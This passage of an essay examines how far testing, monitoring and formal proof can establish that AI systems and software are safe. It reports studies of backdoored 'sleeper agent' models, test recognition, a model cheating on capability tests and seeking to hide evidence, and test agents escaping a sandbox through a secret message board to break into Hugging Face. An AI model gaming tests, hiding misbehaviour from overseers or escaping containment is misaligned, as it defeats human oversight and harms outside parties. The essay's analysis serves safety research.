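A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a developer who has seen no failures would still learn a good deal from such a forecast. The larger problem is how far one can extrapolate. Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, and think the method could extend to the billions of queries that real models receive. Going from a thousand queries to a billion is six orders of magnitude, and the result is hard to check in advance. Jones and colleagues also drew the small and large sets of queries from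 the same source, so their results don't cover users who change their approach after each refusal.

The method also depends on near misses. If a model misbehaves only when given one exact phrase, and similar phrases have no effect, the highest probabilities in a test may not reveal the problem.

### Behaviour that waits for a trigger

Researchers have deliberately trained models that behave well until a particular trigger appears. In *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic and elsewhere trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with hidden security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They then applied the usual safety training of the time, which included showing the models examples of good behaviour and rewarding good answers. The hidden behaviour, called a backdoor, survived this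 training, especially in the largest models. In another experiment, testers searched for prompts that made a model misbehave and trained it not to misbehave in response to them. This could teach the model to recognise its real trigger more precisely, so that it looked safe to the testers but still misbehaved when the trigger appeared.

The experiment showed that a model can behave well in tests, even after safety training, and still have such a backdoor. The researchers had put the backdoors there themselves, so the experiment didn't show that ordinary training produces them.

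Later work was somewhat more encouraging. In April 2024, Anthropic researchers reported in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* that a simple statistical test on a model's internal activity could detect almost perfectly when one of these models was about to misbehave. They didn't need to know the trigger to build the test. But they warned that backdoors planted by researchers might be unusually easy to detect, and the test works only once the trigger has appeared. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024), Price and colleagues made models misbehave when they read news from after the end of their training data. Safety training removed this backdoor more easily than one with a simple fixed trigger, although the difference was smaller in the larger model they tried.

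Hilton imagines a similar model that checks, at every input, whether it is 2032 yet, and behaves perfectly until then. The rule of three would give a correct limit on its failure rate before 2032, but that limit would be useless afterwards. Testers could change the dates on the newspaper articles they give it, but a capable model might detect other details that don't fit.

### When no feasible test can find the backdoor

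Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, if a standard assumption of cryptography is true, even cleverer testers can't find a backdoor's trigger in some cases.

The main theorem of "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" concerns classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories, such as loan applications into "approve" and "refuse". For any classifier, there is a second version with a backdoor and a secret key. Whoever has the key can change any input slightly to get the answer they want. Someone without the key can test both versions, choosing each input in light of earlier answers, but no feasible amount of testing will find even one input on which the two versions differ, except with negligible probability. The version with the backdoor is therefore just as accurate as the original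 on any ordinary test.

The assumption is that secure digital signatures exist. A digital signature is a string that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can feasibly produce. Banks and software companies rely on these signatures, and most cryptographers believe they are secure, but nobody has proved it. A proof would also settle the open question of whether P equals NP, by showing that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find.

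This is a limit on feasible work. The problem is still decidable, since a tester with unlimited time could compare the two versions on every input of a fixed length. The theorem shows that if a model's supplier is dishonest and competent, a customer who can only query the model can't reliably detect a backdoor. It doesn't show that backdoors are common.

The result about questioning a model leaves open what a customer could learn by reading its weights. Hilton's example is a model that misbehaves only when a certain scrambling function turns its input into a long string of zeros. The function is quick to calculate, but finding such an input may take longer than anyone can wait. Someone inspecting the model's weights might still notice the branch that causes the bad behaviour and remove it without ever finding an input that triggers it. This is one reason for trying to estimate a network's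 behaviour from its weights.

Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that reading the weights isn't always enough to find a backdoor. In one simple training method, the first layer of the network is random and only the last layer learns. A dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor by choosing the supposedly random numbers, and even someone with all the weights and training data can't feasibly tell the result from an honestly trained network. The proof needs a more specialised assumption, that a particular problem of finding hidden structure in noisy data is hard. The theorem covers a narrow family of small networks, and no one has proved the same for language models as developers train them.

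A backdoor that nobody can detect may still be removable. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2024) showed that if a model's intended task is simple enough in a precise mathematical sense, one can correct the model's answers, and so disable any backdoor, without knowing whether the model has one.

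## What if the system reacts to the test, or the test does harm?

A tester who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger can run a model thousands of times and never set it off. The test can also act as a trigger, if a system behaves well because something in its input is typical of tests. "Run it and see" assumes that the test doesn't change the system's behavior and that the run does no damage. Both assumptions are safe for Wolfram's Turing machines, which respond only to the symbols on their tape and can only change those symbols, but much less safe for an AI agent that can reason about its situation and use a computer.

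### A car that recognised the test

In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests. In the laboratory, a car runs on rollers through a fixed schedule of speeds, and nobody turns the steering wheel. The software monitored the steering, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. If these matched a test, the software ran the exhaust controls fully. On the road it weakened them, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

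The laboratory measurements were accurate for a car on rollers, but repeating them would not have shown how the car behaved on the road. Researchers at West Virginia University found the difference by putting measuring equipment in cars and driving them on ordinary roads.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote their switch on purpose, so anyone with the code could have looked for it. A language model might pick up a similar switch in training without anybody writing one. If training rewards good behaviour mainly in situations that look like tests, nobody can tell from the training record whether the model behaves well everywhere or only in those situations.

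### Signs that a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. The simplest way to measure it is to read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, and count how often it mentions a possible test. Researchers can also give the model a mix of records from tests and real use and ask it to tell them apart, or look for a pattern in the network's internal activity that differs between tests and real use.

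In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, reported that evaluation awareness, measured from what the model wrote, rose from 2% to 20.6% over an experimental OpenAI training run. This measure can be too low, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, or too high, because a model that writes longer reasoning has more chances to mention one.

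Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. To check whether it does, researchers can find the internal pattern that goes with being tested, weaken it while the model runs, and see whether the behaviour changes, a technique called steering. When Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests, which suggests that part of its good behaviour there depended on recognising them. But steering can disturb other things in the network too, so some of the extra misbehaviour may have had nothing to do with tests.

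### One model, three scores

A model can also react to a test by cheating. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, encountered this in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR was trying to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. The test consists of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

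METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol got hold of hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up, and the result depended almost entirely on what it did with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
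|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range where the test is reliable |

None of these ways of counting cheating attempts shows what METR wanted to know. If an attempt counts as a failure, the model is scored as unable to do a task that it may never have properly tried, and if it counts as a success, the model gets credit for breaking the test. Leaving the attempts out left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why that interval is so wide. METR considered none of the three figures robust, and relied on other test scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of its rivals.

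METR also noticed that the model reasoned a lot about the test environment, and OpenAI told METR about incidents including attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that people had caught all this, because it suggests that they would also catch something worse. I think this is reasonable for a model that misbehaves as openly as GPT-5.6 Sol. But METR adds that it might worry more if future models were seen to misbehave much less, since they may have learned to avoid detection rather than to behave better.

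### Different norms behind the same results

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a theorem about this ambiguity. He uses "hypothesis" for a complete account of how a model would behave in every possible interaction, including any norms or goals behind the behaviour. The theorem has three assumptions:

- testers see the model's behaviour in only a finite set of interactions,
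- the model's behaviour may depend on signals that are correlated with being tested,
- and there are two hypotheses that agree on all the tested interactions but differ on some others.

No test of this kind can tell the two hypotheses apart. The probability of a conversation is the product of the probabilities of each message from the tester and each reply from the model. Each reply in the test has the same probability under both hypotheses, so every possible test result does too, and no result can be evidence for one over the other.

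The first assumption is true of any language model in practice. The argument rests almost entirely on the third, which is close to the conclusion itself and can hold without evaluation awareness. For example, no test on inputs up to 62 can distinguish Wolfram's machines 453 and 118050142, but a test on 63 does. With evaluation awareness, more tests of the same kind may not help, because the model can recognise each new one too.

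The theorem also leaves open how likely the bad hypothesis is. Santos-Grueiro considers the objection that training favours simple rules, and "behave well" is simpler than "behave well when tested". He answers it with an experiment on Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model from Meta. He trained it on about 1,500 examples to output the label "refuse" when told in its standing instructions that it was under evaluation, and "comply" when told that it was in use. On new questions, it chose the right label every time when the instructions used the exact wording from training.

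This shows that a model can easily learn such a switch when somebody trains it to, but not that ordinary training would produce one. The model had also learned to respond to a particular phrase, much like the backdoored models in the last section, rather than to tests in general. When Santos-Grueiro reworded the instructions, it gave a valid label in only 960 of 2,880 cases, and 959 of those labels were "refuse", whether the instructions described a test or real use.

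His simulated example is closer to the Volkswagen case. An agent has to cross a grid without stepping into lava. The bridge always has guardrails in the tests, but only half the time in use. One agent avoids lava everywhere, while another takes a risky shortcut whenever it sees few guardrails. In 100,000 test runs each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In use, the rates were 0.024% and 48.381%. A tester who thought of removing the guardrails would have found the problem almost at once. But nobody has a list of all the features that might change a language model's behavior the way the guardrails changed this agent's.

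One could try to make tests so realistic that no such features remain. Suppose the best possible guesser, shown an equal mix of test inputs and real ones, labels only 55% of them correctly. Then no behaviour of the model can be more than 10 percentage points more common in real use than in tests. If the gap were larger, one could beat 55% by watching the model and guessing "real" whenever the behaviour occurred and "test" otherwise.

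Santos-Grueiro states a limit of this kind as

*V* ≤ √(2*I*),

where *V* is the largest possible difference in the probability of any behaviour and *I* is the mutual information, a measure of how much the input gives away about whether it comes from a test. For the 55% guesser, *I* is about 0.005, which again makes the limit 0.1.

This gives testers a definite target, but one that is hard to meet when the danger lies in rare behaviour. A model that never did something dangerous in tests but did it in one of every ten conversations in use would still be within the 10-point limit. Lowering the limit to one in a million would require that even the best guesser be right no more than 50.00005% of the time.

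Santos-Grueiro thinks testers should examine what happens inside the network as well as its behaviour, because two models that behave identically in a test may differ internally. He accepts that current tools for this may not be good enough for strong guarantees. He doesn't claim that tests are useless or that good behaviour is a sign of deception.

### Tests that reached real systems

Running a copy of a system is harmless only if the copy can't affect anything outside the test. Developers usually run agents in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that limits what the agent can reach. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a case in July 2026 when a sandbox at OpenAI failed to do this.

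The company was testing how well its models could break into software, using 898 tasks called ExploitGym. It applied weaker safeguards than it does for customers so that it could measure the models' full abilities. The agents were supposed to work without internet access or contact with one another, but they found security flaws in an internal service that they could all reach, exchanged messages through it and got onto the internet. Some then looked for solutions on other companies' systems. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, ran their own code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data.

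The tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may have no solution. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident. OpenAI concluded that its agents seldom gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible, and that some took greater risks as they went on.

The agents' reaction to the test was part of what made it harmful. Many had already found the string of text that counted as the answer, by a shortcut, but they kept going because they had read about the test online and expected the grader to check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so their continued attack on a real company did not raise their scores.

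OpenAI asked the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research to investigate the period from 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026). Their report focuses on how the agents used a secret message board to carry out the attack together. OpenAI adds that some agents declined to take part, including one that wrote in its reasoning that the others' actions were unethical.

OpenAI had tested the sandbox beforehand. But the claim that a sandbox will hold is about every run, whatever the agents try, and the earlier tests hadn't covered the previously unknown flaws that these agents found. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI also missed some warnings and failed to act on others. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the people who dealt with a related outage in July didn't know how much this mattered.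 OpenAI linked its agents to the attack only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had made the breach public.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its own models had broken into real systems during tests, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. eWEEK's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* says Meta has revealed similar incidents.

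These tests probably made the models look more dangerous than they would be in ordinary use. When OpenAI later repeated the ExploitGym tasks with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some conditions. Developers have good reason to test a model without its safeguards, because someone may get round them, but a sandbox failure does the most damage during such a test.

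### A safety case before the run

If a run may do harm, developers need some evidence that it is safe before they start it. Other dangerous industries use safety cases for this purpose. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Anthropic thinks it is probably infeasible to guarantee mathematically that an AI system is safe in the real world, and suggests that a safety case should ideally limit the probability that training or deploying the system will cause a catastrophe.

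On 29 September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers prepare a safety case before a training run for the most capable ("frontier") models. The proposal covers reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. According to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家, several senior managers, including the head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review the safety case, and each could veto the run. If nobody answered an urgent alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

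The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* groups the proposed safeguards under alignment training, containment and monitoring. Much of the evidence for them could exist before a run begins:

- Reviewers can go through the training tasks and remove those that are broken or that reward cheating.
- Developers can have earlier versions of the model attack the sandbox and repair the gaps they find.
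- They can replay records of past misbehaviour and measure how much of it the monitoring system catches.
- They can measure how often an earlier version recognises tests, and refuse to go on if this exceeds a set threshold.

The threshold could backfire if training also punished models for mentioning tests, because the models might simply stop mentioning them. OpenAI therefore recommends that automated graders never see a model's chain of thought.

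Every item on this list concerns an earlier model, but the run is meant to produce a more capable one. A sandbox that contained last month's version may not contain next month's. Developers can narrow the gap between the model they tested and the one they are training by stopping at intervals to update the safety case. They can also start with smaller runs, as OpenAI did in August when it put its largest planned run on hold to gather evidence from them. Both methods require developers to extrapolate from a weaker model to a stronger one, which works better for average performance than for new kinds of behaviour.

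OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomes the list of safeguards but doubts that doing everything on it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He has a point, because a safety case must also explain why the safeguards are enough when taken together.

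The claims that Apollo Research agreed to assess at OpenAI in November come closer to such an argument. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, another of Mowshowitz's posts, reports that Apollo will examine whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers' intentions, whether demanding tests bring out such behaviour, whether models have attempted it in internal use, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The last question is important because the absence of observed attempts would mean much less if a model could plan subversion without leaving signs in its reasoning.

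### Realistic tests, monitoring and staged release

If a system recognises unrealistic tests, developers can make them more realistic by building them from records of real use instead of inventing scenarios. But realism conflicts with containment. An agent with full internet access can attack real companies, while an agent that notices it is cut off has a clue that it isn't in ordinary use. OpenAI chose containment for training. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, says that the company now trains its frontier models without live internet access. Given what happened in July, this seems right, but it makes the training environment differ from the world in a way that a capable model can detect.

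Monitoring in use avoids this problem because it observes the real system in the real setting, like the equipment in the cars on the road. OpenAI found that if its current chain-of-thought monitor had been running in July, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had improved the monitor with knowledge of the incident, so it may do less well on the next one. A monitor also has to raise the alarm before the damage is done, and somebody has to respond. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects its staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

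Monitoring may become less effective as AI models become more capable, which is when people need it most. In December, OpenAI proposed that developers show they have adequate safeguards before their models pass each agreed level of capability. The Greek site InfoCom, in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), reports that the requirements for the first level would focus on whether people can still monitor the models, because OpenAI has found that more capable models are harder to monitor.

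Staged release means giving a model to a few users first and widening access only if nothing goes wrong. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case where this worked. During limited internal use, a model built for long tasks failed in ways that the company's earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, added tests and a monitor that follows a whole session instead of single actions, and then restored limited access. When it replayed some of the situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity.

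A small first stage limits the harm from common failures and reveals them early, but it can't rule out rare ones. A model could behave well while it has few permissions and differently once it has more. The first stage also has to be safe. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were mostly copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

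## What does a proof about ordinary software guarantee?

Testing, monitoring and staged release all depend on observed runs. A proof can also cover runs that nobody observes, as the induction for machine 453 did, but that machine has only four rules. Engineers have since proved properties of programs with thousands of lines, and others have searched some of those programs for faults, so there is now evidence of what such proofs guarantee in practice.

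### A loop and its invariant

A short program can show the steps. It divides a whole number *a* by another, *b*, using only subtraction. It starts with a quotient *q* of 0 and a remainder *r* equal to *a*. It repeatedly subtracts *b* from *r* and adds 1 to *q* as long as *r* is at least *b*, and stops when *r* is less than *b*.

The work begins with a specification. This has a precondition, which must be true when the program starts, and a postcondition, which must be true when it ends. The precondition here is that *a* is at least 0 and *b* is at least 1. The postcondition is

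*a* = *qb* + *r* and 0 ≤ *r* < *b*.

The proof also needs a model of the program, a mathematical description of what each instruction does to the computer's memory. This model has to match the real computer. Suppose another program averages two numbers by adding them and halving the result. This always works in ordinary arithmetic, but a computer that stores each number in 8 bits can't hold anything above 255 and starts again from 0. It therefore computes 200 + 100 as 44 and gives the average as 22 instead of 150. If the model used ordinary arithmetic, we could still prove this program correct.

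The loop is the hard part of the division program, because the number of repetitions depends on the input. The usual solution is an invariant, a statement that is true before the first pass through the loop and still true after every pass. Here the invariant is that *a* = *qb* + *r* and *r* is at least 0. For 17 divided by 5, the values are:

| Passes so far | *q* | *r* | 5*q* + *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
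| 0 | 0 | 17 | 17 |
| 1 | 1 | 12 | 17 |
| 2 | 2 | 7 | 17 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 17 |

At the start, *q* is 0 and *r* is *a*, so the invariant is true. Each pass replaces *q* with *q* + 1 and *r* with *r* − *b*. Since (*q* + 1)*b* + (*r* − *b*) = *qb* + *r*, the total stays the same, and *r* can't become negative because a pass happens only when *r* is at least *b*. When the loop ends, *r* is less than *b*, which together with the invariant gives the postcondition. The loop must end because *r* falls by at least 1 on every pass. This step uses the precondition, because if *b* were 0 the program would run forever. No general method finds such an argument for every loop, but the programmer who wrote the loop usually has one in mind.

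The last step is to write the proof in a formal language, so that a computer can check every line. Dafny, the verifier Lederer used, fills in many of the steps automatically. For harder proofs, people guide an interactive theorem prover such as Isabelle or Coq.

### An operating-system kernel

The kernel is the part of an operating system that has unlimited access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine every other program. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) presented what they believed was the first proof that a complete general-purpose kernel always does what its specification requires. The seL4 kernel has 8,700 lines in the programming language C and 600 lines of assembly code, which is close to raw machine instructions. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, the proof covers 7,500 lines of the C and leaves out the assembly code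 and the start-up code.

The team described the kernel at three levels. An abstract specification gives the effect of each request to the kernel, a design adds the data structures, and the C code is what runs. They proved that the C code does only what the design allows, and that the design does only what the specification allows. A reader can then usually find out whether the kernel can do a certain thing by studying the specification, which is about a third as long as the C code.

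Most of the effort went into more than 150 invariants. One requires that in lists where each item points to the next and previous items, these links agree. The team had to prove that every operation in the kernel preserves this, even operations that have nothing to do with lists, since a stray write anywhere could corrupt a link. Adding an item to a list temporarily breaks the rule, so the proof must also show that nothing relies on it until it holds again.

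Designing and writing the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, of which 11 were for seL4 itself and 9 for tools and libraries that other projects can reuse. The proof is 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines for each line of verified C. Klein and colleagues thought that proving a second kernel of this kind would take only 6 person-years.

Before verification of the C code began in earnest, student projects and work on a version for another processor had exposed 16 defects in it. The proof exposed another 144. Many were simple typing errors, but these could often have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. The comparison probably understates a little what testing can find, because the first 16 defects came up in ordinary use, not in a determined search.

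The proof doesn't depend on any assumptions about the programs that run on the kernel. Whatever requests they send, even faulty or malicious ones, the kernel won't crash or get stuck in a loop, provided that the hardware and the other unverified parts work as the team assumed. A chess program with a correct list of legal moves has the same kind of guarantee.

The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code since 2009, despite constant testing and more than a decade of use. Over the same period, small defects turned up in every class of unverified code, including the start-up code, and in the assumptions about the compiler and hardware. Both claims come from the project itself, though it has little reason to invent the defects.

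### A compiler under attack

The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler was correct. A compiler translates a program from a language such as C into machine instructions, and if it makes a mistake, a proof about the C code may not hold for the code that runs. For some versions of seL4, the project has since removed this assumption by verifying the machine code itself. The other way to remove it is to verify the compiler.

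CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the C program prescribes. *Verifying a compiler* (Leroy, 2011), by CompCert's main developer, reports that the proof had taken 50,000 lines of Coq and 4 person-years by then. The guarantee applies only when CompCert produces code. A compiler that rejected every program would also satisfy it, so people still have to test whether CompCert can translate the programs they care about.

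Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), an independent group, tried hard to find bugs in it. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, they wrote Csmith, a program that generates random C programs. They translated each one with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If one compiler's output differed from the rest, that compiler was probably at fault. Csmith had to avoid 191 kinds of operation whose effect the C standard leaves undefined, because correct compilers can produce different results for them.

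"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes three years of testing that led to reports of more than 325 unknown bugs. Every compiler tested produced wrong code for some valid program, but no two unrelated compilers gave the same wrong output in these tests. Taking the majority output as correct therefore worked much better than Knight and Leveson's experiment with 27 versions of one program would suggest.

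"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reports six bugs that led to wrong code in CompCert's front end, the part that reads the C program, which the proof didn't cover. One made a program treat −1 as greater than 1. The paper also reports a gap in CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor. An instruction had 16 bits of space for a number, too few for −44,432, but the model didn't include this limit. The assembler, which runs after CompCert, rejected the faulty instruction, so it did no harm.

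Csmith found no bugs in the verified middle of CompCert, which rearranges programs to make them faster. All the other compilers had bugs there. CompCert's developers then extended the proof to more of the front end, partly because of Csmith bug reports. In about six years of processor time, Csmith found no case where the early 2011 development version produced wrong code. When a later version added a new type of integer, Csmith found cases that the developers had missed, according to a comment on Regehr's *Trust, But Verify*. In those cases the compiler stopped with an internal error, which the proof allows, instead of producing wrong code.

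### Where verified systems fail

The same pattern appeared in distributed systems, in which several computers share a task and must stay consistent when messages go missing or a machine breaks down. Over more than eight months, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues found 16 faults in three such systems with machine-checked proofs (*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, 2017).

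| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verified protocols | 0 | None |
| Code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A server expected each request to arrive in one piece, and crashed when it received part of one |
| Verification tools | 3 | An interruption could make a tool approve incorrect programs |
| Specifications | 2 | A specification didn't rule out carrying out a duplicated request twice |

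One system had a valid proof whose conclusion was false for the released software. The proof assumed a network that never loses or repeats a message, but the servers communicated by a method that can do both, so a late duplicate of an old message could overwrite newer data.

Fonseca and colleagues also reviewed known bugs in unverified distributed systems and found many protocol bugs, even in mature systems. So the proofs seem to have prevented the errors they covered. Three research prototypes and 16 bugs are a small sample, but the result is useful to testers because the faulty connecting code and specifications were typically a few hundred lines long, and tests aimed at these parts detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

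Sometimes the proof covers only a design, and a programmer then writes the program by hand. Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* describes faults in programs that use Raft, a protocol with a formal specification. Antithesis sells software testing, so it has an interest in reporting such faults, but it also expects programmers to produce far more bugs if they start without a specification.

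Chip designers have long used both proof and testing to check their designs. In 2023, a computer took seven and a half hours to prove that a circuit for dividing 64-bit numbers was correct, which testing could not do because there are far too many pairs of inputs to try. The tools used for such proofs search all the states a circuit can reach, and every extra bit of memory can double the number of states. Designers therefore prove that individual blocks, such as a divider, are correct, then simulate the whole chip on random and hand-picked inputs to see whether the blocks work together.

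In principle, a proof about the whole system can assume what has already been proved about one block, without repeating the search. But each block's specification must include everything the block expects from its neighbours. In most of the cases that Fonseca and colleagues found, those expectations were wrong.

### Can a proof that nobody reads convince anyone?

Thirty years before seL4, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that program verification was bound to fail. In their view, mathematicians believe a theorem after colleagues have listened to the proof, referees have checked it, and other people have simplified it and used it, not just because a proof exists. This process also catches mistakes. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and eleven years passed before Percy Heawood found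 the flaw.

De Millo and colleagues thought that program proofs would never get this attention because they are long, shallow and dull, so people could only accept them blindly. Real programs also change all the time, and they saw no reason to believe that a proof would survive a change to a single line. They predicted that an automatic verifier, if anyone built one, would never return "VERIFIED" for a real-life program.

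A reply, *Letter to the Editor*, appeared in the same journal that year. A later note on it praises some of the paper's observations but objects that the paper framed the choice as one between sensible engineering without verification and a version of verification that only naive supporters believed in. The argument about the paper's tone has continued. Lipton (2019), in *A Polemical Overreach?*, reports that the paper was about to appear in a collection of classics and that a colleague of the editor had complained of its "polemical overreach".

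The prediction about the verdict was wrong, at least for a program the size of seL4. Its proof would fill about 3,500 printed pages, and no member of the team could keep all of it in mind. But nobody needs to, because a small, simple program can check the record of the proof that Isabelle produces. People still need the social process that De Millo and colleagues describe, but they can use it to examine the specification, the list of assumptions and the checker, which are much shorter than the proof and which people can read.

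Their point about change was partly right. The seL4 team took a day to write a new request that combined several existing ones, and less than a week to prove it correct. Adding interrupts and some other major features changed 12% of the prototype's code and added another 37%. Updating the proof then took one and a half to two person-years, about a third of the time the team had spent on verification until then. That is a lot of work for a company that updates its product every month, though much less than starting again.

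Another of their objections still stands. What people want from a program is informal, so somebody has to translate it into a formal specification without a proof that the translation is right. Klein and colleagues accept that their proof doesn't guarantee that the specification describes what users expect.

### The moon and the overheated chip

The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith gave this objection its best-known form in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985). In October 1960, an American early-warning radar in Greenland detected the rising moon and reported it as a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The system may have done exactly what its specification required, because nobody had thought of the moon when writing the specification.

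Smith argued that a program deals with the world only through a model that leaves almost everything out. A proof can show that the program agrees with its specification, but both are descriptions, and no proof can settle whether they fit the world. *There will always be another moonrise* concludes that designers can't list every circumstance in advance. Borning (1987) reports several occasions after 1960 on which the American warning system wrongly indicated an attack.

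Testing has the same weakness if the testers write every test themselves, since they won't simulate a moonrise if they haven't thought of it. But a month of running the radar outdoors, with nobody ready to fire back, would have included several moonrises. Observation in the real setting has an advantage over proof because it can reveal circumstances that nobody anticipated.

How much Smith's gap matters depends on the specification. seL4's specification covers the memory and processor of a single computer, which engineers designed to be describable. A specification for missile warning has to distinguish missiles from everything else a radar might pick up.

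In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that no proof can establish what a physical computer will do. The word "program" can mean a text or a process in a physical machine. We can reason about the text as we do about mathematics, and prove what an ideal machine would do with it. But a real chip may overheat or have a manufacturing flaw, and we can learn only from experience how closely it behaves like the ideal one.

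Ten computer scientists wrote an angry protest to the *Communications of the ACM*, which had published the article. They argued that he had refuted a claim that experts in verification don't make. An engineer's calculation for a bridge is also about an idealised bridge, and it is still useful even though real steel can rust.

Fetzer was right about the logic, and the seL4 team later wrote that verification "can never be absolute". A proof guarantees that if the hardware, the tools and the remaining unverified code behave as the model assumes, the program meets its specification on every input. Whether they do behave that way is an empirical question, but it is often easier to answer than whether a new program works. A new program has been checked only by its own tests, whereas a common type of processor runs millions of programs, any of which might expose a fault. A proof checker that many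 projects use also gets this kind of testing, on a smaller scale.

This record comes mostly from ordinary use, and an attacker may look for conditions that ordinary use never creates. In 2014, Yoongu Kim and colleagues showed that repeatedly reading the same row of a memory chip could change the contents of neighbouring rows. A proof that assumes reliable memory doesn't cover a program that deliberately exploits this effect.

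The specification is usually as new as the program, so it has no track record. The seL4 developers therefore also test verified code. Some tests check whether the kernel does what its developers intended. If one of these fails even though the proof is valid, the mistake is in the specification. Other tests cover hardware that the proof assumes works correctly, such as the cache, a small, fast memory inside the processor.

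### AI systems that write proofs

Most software has remained unverified because proofs take so much work, and AI may greatly reduce that work. Writing proofs is an unusually safe task to give to AI because, as with proof-carrying code, the checker rejects an invalid proof no matter who wrote it.

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, gave language models formal specifications and asked them for a program and a proof that it met the specification. The models succeeded on 82% of the problems in Dafny, 44% in Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust, and 27% in the proof checker Lean. On an older set of problems, which asks only for the proof of an existing Dafny program, the best score had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year. These were mostly short exercises, far simpler than an operating-system kernel. The models tested are now more than a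 year old, and current ones would probably do considerably better.

Writing the specification is a separate skill. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on it with 189 programming tasks in Lean. With one attempt at each, the best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, wrote correct code for 61.4% of the tasks and a valid proof for only 3.6%. It wrote an adequate specification, neither too weak nor too strict, for 51%.

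The checker reports a failed proof, but it may give no warning about a bad specification. Suppose an AI system writes a specification for the division program above but leaves out the condition that *r* must be less than *b*. A program that sets *q* to 0 and *r* to *a* and then stops will satisfy it. The proof will be valid, but the program will report that 17 divided by 5 is 0 with a remainder of 17. A precondition that can never be true is even worse, because then every program satisfies the specification.

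Dafny and Lean both let an author assume a claim without proving it, but a simple search will find these assumptions. One can also test a specification by giving it wrong answers, such as 0 remainder 17, to see whether it rejects them. This can expose a missing condition, but only if one of the wrong answers violates it. It won't help with a circumstance that nobody has thought of.

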